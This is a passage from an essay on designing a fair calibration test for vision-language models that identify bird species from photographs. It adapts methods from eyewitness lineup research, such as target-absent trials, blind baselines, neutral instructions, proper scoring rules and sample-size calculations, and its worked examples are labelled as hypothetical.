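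The researchers' most important finding for a test of confidence is that removing the right answer only slightly lowered the probabilities the models gave to the options. Most of the probability then went to wrong options.

The answer format also affects how often a model declines. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that GPT-4o declined 57% of one group of unanswerable picture questions when they came with options and 89% when they did not. A warbler test should therefore also show every photograph without a page and ask the model to name the bird. *MoHoBench* tested 28 models on more than 12,000 unanswerable picture questions and found that most failed to decline when they should have. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports that even simple rules based on a model's confidence worked better than letting the model decide whether to answer under an ordinary prompt, which is a reason to record a confidence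 figure on every trial instead of only counting refusals.

A hypothetical example shows what target-absent trials add. Suppose a model sees 1,000 photographs, each once with the right page and once with the wrong one (the target-absent trial). With the right page, it names a species with at least 95% confidence 470 times and is right 450 times, or 96%, so it would look well calibrated if the test ended there. With the wrong page, it names a species just as confidently 80 times and is wrong every time. Across all trials, 450 of its 550 answers at that confidence level are right, or 82%.

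The 50% base rate is a choice, so the report should make it easy to replace. Let H be the rate of confident right answers when the bird is on the page, W the rate of confident wrong answers when it is on the page, and F the rate of confident picks when it is not. For a base rate b,

share right = b × H / (b × H + b × W + (1 − b) × F)

| How often the bird is on the page | Confident identifications that are right |
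|---|---|
| Always | 96% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 57% |

### Checking what the options give away

If a question mentions bright plumage and only one of the six birds on the page is brightly coloured, anyone can choose the right bird without the photograph. Police lineups can have the same problem, and the usual check is the mock-witness test. People who never saw the crime try to pick out the suspect, using either the real witness's description or no information at all. In a fair six-person lineup, about one in six of them picks the suspect.

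A second measure is the lineup's effective size, the number of people in it who are plausible choices. The psychologist Colin Tredoux's version is

E = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of mock witnesses who pick each person. If all six are equally popular, E is 6. If everyone picks the same person, E is 1.

Menne and colleagues gave this test to 753 mock witnesses, using either ordinary photographs or morphs as fillers. A morph blends two faces, and German police may use them because the law protects the identity of fillers. The mock witnesses picked the suspect 25% of the time among ordinary fillers and 47.5% of the time among morphs, and the lineup's effective size fell from 4.51 to 3.44. Blending leaves soft edges and faint shadows, so the suspect's unaltered photograph stood out.

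The researchers then showed other participants the film and gave them the same lineups. These witnesses were also drawn to the suspect among morphs when the instructions said that a photograph might stand out and discouraged them from rejecting the lineup. The effect disappeared with ordinary instructions. Mock witnesses look for an odd picture, so a lineup can fail the mock-witness test because of a clue that witnesses ignore when looking for a face they remember.

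A mock-witness test of lineup fairness also needs enough participants. *The Jena Eyewitness Research Stimuli (JERS)* reports this test for two thieves in nine-person lineups, where each person would be picked about 11% of the time if the lineup were fair. Mock witnesses picked the second thief 13.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 7.3% to 18.9%. That result is consistent with a fair lineup, but also with one in which the thief is picked 1.7 times as often as he would be in a fair lineup.

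The counterpart for models is the image-blind baseline, in which the model gets the question and options without the picture. On the illustrated Vietnamese exam questions, Dang and colleagues found that leading models got 51.5% right this way, compared with 25.9% for guessing. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs every question in four versions: complete, without the image, without the question, and with only the options. The options-only version corresponds to a mock witness who has no description.

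The wording of the prompt also affects a blind check, but the error is in the opposite direction from the mock-witness test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six well-known benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average and often described images they had never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A blind check that only asks for guesses can therefore miss part of the problem, so a careful designer also runs it without saying that the images are missing.

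Some patterns that reveal answers can be found only by learning from other questions in the same test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a test into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and measured its accuracy on the fifth, repeating this for each part. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored almost the same without pictures, 24.2% and 25.5%. Training added 5.4 points on the first set and 13.6 on the second. The second gain was larger because that set's questions followed templates in which some answers were much more common than others. In another test of this kind, books were the closer of two objects in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them.

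Random guessing can also be too weak a baseline when answers are numbers. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 models to measure parts of beetles, and 15 did no better than a rule that gave the same figure for every specimen.

It is tempting to delete every question that a model can answer blind, but for a confidence test this causes a new distortion. Asadi and colleagues deleted any question that at least one of three models got right without the image. On a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, this removed 77%. But three models guessing independently would get at least one right on

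1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the questions, so luck alone could account for much of the loss. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. A model that repeats its blind answer is bound to be wrong on questions selected this way, however good the questions are. Asadi and colleagues do warn that the scores only allow comparisons among the three models. The two-page design avoids the problem, since it balances the answers in advance and the designer has no need to delete anything. The blind run then only has to confirm that accuracy is close to one in six, and the designer can publish it next to the main result.

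The pages cannot prevent the model from using clues in the photograph other than the bird itself. Reeds behind a bird might reveal its species, as might the style of a museum photograph. Running the test again with the bird masked and the background left in place would show how much the model can infer from the surroundings.

### How alike the options should be

The National Academies advise police to choose fillers who fit the witness's description, not fillers who look like the suspect, because the description reflects what the witness remembers. Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces* that matching fillers to the suspect can make all six faces look nearly identical, which leaves hardly any feature by which a witness could recognise the culprit.

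Every warbler on a page should fit the description a birdwatcher might give, such as "small, greenish, pale stripe over the eye", but an expert should be able to use the photograph to tell them apart. If two species differ only in their song, no model can honestly report high confidence, and a mistake is weak evidence of how well it judges its own visual ability. At least two experts should therefore name each bird independently, without seeing the pages.

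Bell and colleagues found that witnesses were less drawn to the suspect when the lineup's fillers were made with an image generator than when they were real photographs. Generated fillers are useful for police, but real photographs from a single source are safer for testing models, which may pick up traces of the generator that people overlook.

Similarity also affects how often a model detects that the answer is missing. Most open models in the video test were worse at detecting this on questions about time and sequence, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the deleted answer. The confident error rate F might therefore be 2% when the missing bird resembles nothing on the page and 20% when its closest relative is there. The designer should include both kinds of question and publish F for each, since a user who searches a large gallery will mostly encounter the second kind.

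### The number of options, their order and the instructions

Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) tested lineups of 6, 9 and 12 people on 1,584 students for their *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*. The students watched short films of thefts, and about half the lineups contained the thief.

| People in the lineup | All decisions that were right | Estimated picks of an innocent suspect | Suspect picks that were right |
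|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.8% | 4.9% | 92.3% |
| 9 | 60.5% | 4.3% | 93.4% |
| 12 | 56.2% | 3.4% | 94.7% |

Larger lineups led to more mistakes overall, but the differences in the last two columns were small enough to be due to chance. The extra mistakes were mostly choices of fillers, which do no harm because fillers are known to be innocent, whereas a birdwatcher has no options already known to be wrong. A model test should therefore offer as many options as the setting it imitates, such as a field-guide page or a list of 50 candidates from a search, and results for one number of options shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

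Instructions can partly make up for a small lineup. Therre et al. (2025) compared three-person and six-person lineups in two experiments. They told some witnesses that the culprit might or might not be present, and led others to believe he probably wasn't. The second instruction reduced guessing. Three-person lineups with this instruction produced more correct identifications than six-person lineups with the neutral one, and no more identifications of innocent suspects.

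The researchers' model of guessing shows why. If the lineup is fair and a witness does not notice that the culprit is absent, the chance of picking the innocent suspect is

g / n

where g is the chance that the witness guesses at all and n is the number of people in the lineup. Halving n doubles the risk, unless the instruction also halves g.

A pessimistic instruction would bias a calibration test. If a model is told that the bird is probably missing when it is there half the time, it should lower its confidence, but the test would record this as underconfidence. A fair test would use neutral wording, telling the model that the bird may or may not be on the page and that "none of these" is as acceptable an answer as any species.

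Models can also favour an option because of its position, so a designer should shuffle the species and "none of these" together for every trial. Miyai and colleagues asked each question several times with the options rotated, and a model passed only if it was right every time. This guards well against lucky guesses but doesn't suit a test of confidence. If a model states 75% and is right in three of four rotations, it is perfectly calibrated, but under this rule it would fail the question. A test of confidence should count each rotation as a separate answer.

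### Asking for the answer and the confidence

The model should give its answer and its confidence in one reply, in a new conversation, before anyone comments on the answer. This adapts the last of the pristine conditions for lineups. The prompt should also define the confidence figure, for example as "the probability, from 0 to 100, that the species you named is correct". Without a definition, a model might give its confidence that the bird is some kind of warbler, rather than the particular species it named.

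A two-step question can get a probability from a model even when it would otherwise choose none of the options. Fitzgerald and colleagues first asked participants which face was most like the person they remembered, and then whether it was that person. A model can likewise name the closest species on the page and then state the probability that it is the right one. That probability should be low if the bird is missing. This question tests whether confidence falls when the bird is absent, but it doesn't test whether the model will answer "none of these", so it works best as a second prompt alongside one that allows that answer.

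Results from a single prompt can mislead. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to check each option against the video before answering, it picked "none" in 48.2% of the altered questions, up from 17.4% without that instruction. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and its average reply grew from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000. Anyone comparing models would want to know which prompt produced a score. The designer should fix perhaps four prompts in advance, including one that a normal user might type, and publish the results for all of them. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores would make the model look better than it will be in use.

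Testers should also run each prompt several times on the same photograph, with the settings that users get. If one run returns "willow warbler, 95%" and the next returns "chiffchaff, 95%", at least one of those figures is unjustified. The repeats show how steady the confidence is, but they add little to the effective sample size, as a later calculation shows.

### Photographs like the ones people take

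A test made up only of sharp portraits of common birds would overstate a model's ability, and one made up only of blurred pictures of rare birds would understate it, so a test should include both in known proportions. Rayeed and colleagues ranked species by how many pictures of them were in a huge biological collection, and treated the top third as easy and the bottom third as hard. The number of pictures is a rough guide to what a model has seen in training, and it does not depend on which questions any model got wrong.

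Picture quality should vary separately from how familiar the species is. If all the photographs of rare birds are poor, nobody can tell whether a model's confidence fell because the species was unfamiliar or because the bird was hard to see. The test should ideally include sharp and poor photographs of both common and rare species. The poor ones should have natural flaws, such as leaves in front of the bird or too much distance, since artificial blur can leave traces that a model learns to detect.

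Better pictures may not help with both target-present and target-absent trials. When Wang and colleagues gave models more frames of a video, the models answered ordinary questions more accurately but became less likely to detect that the right answer was missing. A test should therefore report results for the two kinds of trial separately at each level of picture quality.

The test has to include easy photographs. Moonshot discarded the WorldVQA questions that all its screening models got right, which raised the measured overconfidence. If four in ten photographs sent to a birdwatching app show common garden birds, about four in ten test photographs should too. An extra set of hard photographs is useful for studying failures, as long as its results are kept separate.

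### What to report

The table continues the invented example with all the species the model named, at any confidence.

| Stated confidence | Species named | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 550 | 450 | 82% | 78–85% |
| 80–94% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 44–56% |
| Below 80% | 400 | 100 | 25% | 21–29% |

The counts matter as much as the percentages because they show how often a user would see each confidence level. The model answered "none of these" in the other 750 trials and was right in 600 of them. Those answers need their own row, or their own table if the model rates its confidence in them. Eyewitnesses' confidence predicts their accuracy less well when they pick nobody.

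The next step is to measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right names from wrong ones. With each band as one level of confidence, the AUROC for the named species is 0.77. This is fairly good, even though the highest confidence figures are far too high.

The report should also include a proper scoring rule, which is a score that a model can't improve on average by misstating its confidence. The Brier score is one. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is

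p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second part does not depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c equals p. ECE has no such property, as the example of Model A showed. If average confidence in the three bands is 97%, 87% and 60%, with little spread inside each, the Brier score is about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% for everything.

Finally, the report should show how the score changes with the penalty for mistakes. In the next table, each wrong name loses λ points, as before, and "none of these" counts as declining. Scores are per 100 trials.

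| The user acts on | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every named species | 7.5 | −47.5 | −212.5 |
| Names at 80% or more | 17.5 | −7.5 | −82.5 |
| Names at 95% or more | 17.5 | 7.5 | −22.5 |

Someone keeping a casual list of garden birds could use this model and ignore its less confident names, but it is unsuitable, even at its most confident, for anyone who considers a wrong name nine times as bad as a right name is good. Neither an average of the three columns nor a ranking based on any one of them would show this difference.

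### How many confident answers are enough

Suppose a better model names 100 birds at top confidence and gets all 100 right. If its true error rate were 3%, it would still have a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, chance of doing this. The highest error rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level solves

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 3/n for n flawless answers. With 100 answers, the limit is 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 flawless answers, and getting it below 0.1%, the standard in the earlier mushroom example, takes 2,995.

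Even a very good model will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long test, so the plan should allow for some.

| Mistakes at top confidence | Answers needed to put the error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would meet the 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 correct answers in a row. A researcher who planned for exactly 299 answers would therefore usually fail to show that this model meets the standard.

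These figures count only confident answers, so the test needs more trials in total. If the model gives a confidence of 95% or more in one trial out of ten, collecting 299 such answers takes about 3,000 trials. The less often a model gives high confidence, the longer the test must be. Moore and colleagues had the same problem with adult witnesses, who almost never gave the top rating.

Repeats do not solve it. Suppose a model answers ten times about each of 100 photographs, and its mistakes on the same photograph have a correlation of 0.8. The 1,000 answers are then worth only

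1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 122

independent ones. The same caution applies to several photographs of one bird, and to the two-page design, which uses every photograph twice. A simple remedy is to calculate the intervals by drawing whole photographs at random from the results, with all their answers attached, and repeating this a few thousand times. More species and more photographers add more information than more runs.

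### Objections

The test's 50% base rate can be criticised as arbitrary, because nobody knows how often a birdwatcher's warbler is missing from the page, and the headline accuracy moves from 96% to 57% depending on the rate assumed. Publishing H, W and F separately answers much of this objection, because users can then calculate accuracy with their own base rate. A model that starts every trial in a new conversation also can't learn the test's base rate as it goes along, as a person might. The choice of missing birds is more open to criticism, because F depends on it and no formula can convert results for distant species into results for lookalikes.

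Companies may also train their models on the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as a benchmark. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points when it could see the video and by 18.8 points when it could not, so most of the gain may have come from learning patterns in the questions. Improvements in calibration can also fail to carry over to other questions. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with a reward that subtracts the Brier penalty. Afterwards, its ECE was 2.6 points on problems from the same collection as its training data, but 33.5 points on a harder set of university-level questions.

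Training a model to lower its Brier score is good if the improvement carries over to new photographs. To find out whether it does, the designer has to keep the test photographs private and replace them regularly. Similarly, Fitzgerald and colleagues advise against using their films on popular paid-survey sites because participants there may have seen them in other studies. However, outsiders can't check private photographs for wrong labels. Releasing each set after replacing it would allow such checks, but too late to correct decisions already based on the scores.

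The hardest objection to answer is that a threshold that works in the test may fail elsewhere. In the invented example, acting only on names given at 95% confidence or more earns 7.5 points per 100 trials when λ is 3 and the bird is on the page half the time. If the bird is there only 20% of the time, the same rule loses 11.4 points. The formula can correct for a change in base rate, but different cameras, species and prompts change H, W and F themselves. Moon's adjusted probabilities had the same problem on a new set of questions.

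No general test can remove this problem, so anyone who relies on a threshold should check it on their own pictures. A smaller test is enough when errors matter less. A bird club that wants to know whether the error rate at top confidence is below 5% needs 59 confident answers, all correct, about birds its members have already identified. A mushroom club checking for a rate below 0.1% would need almost 3,000.
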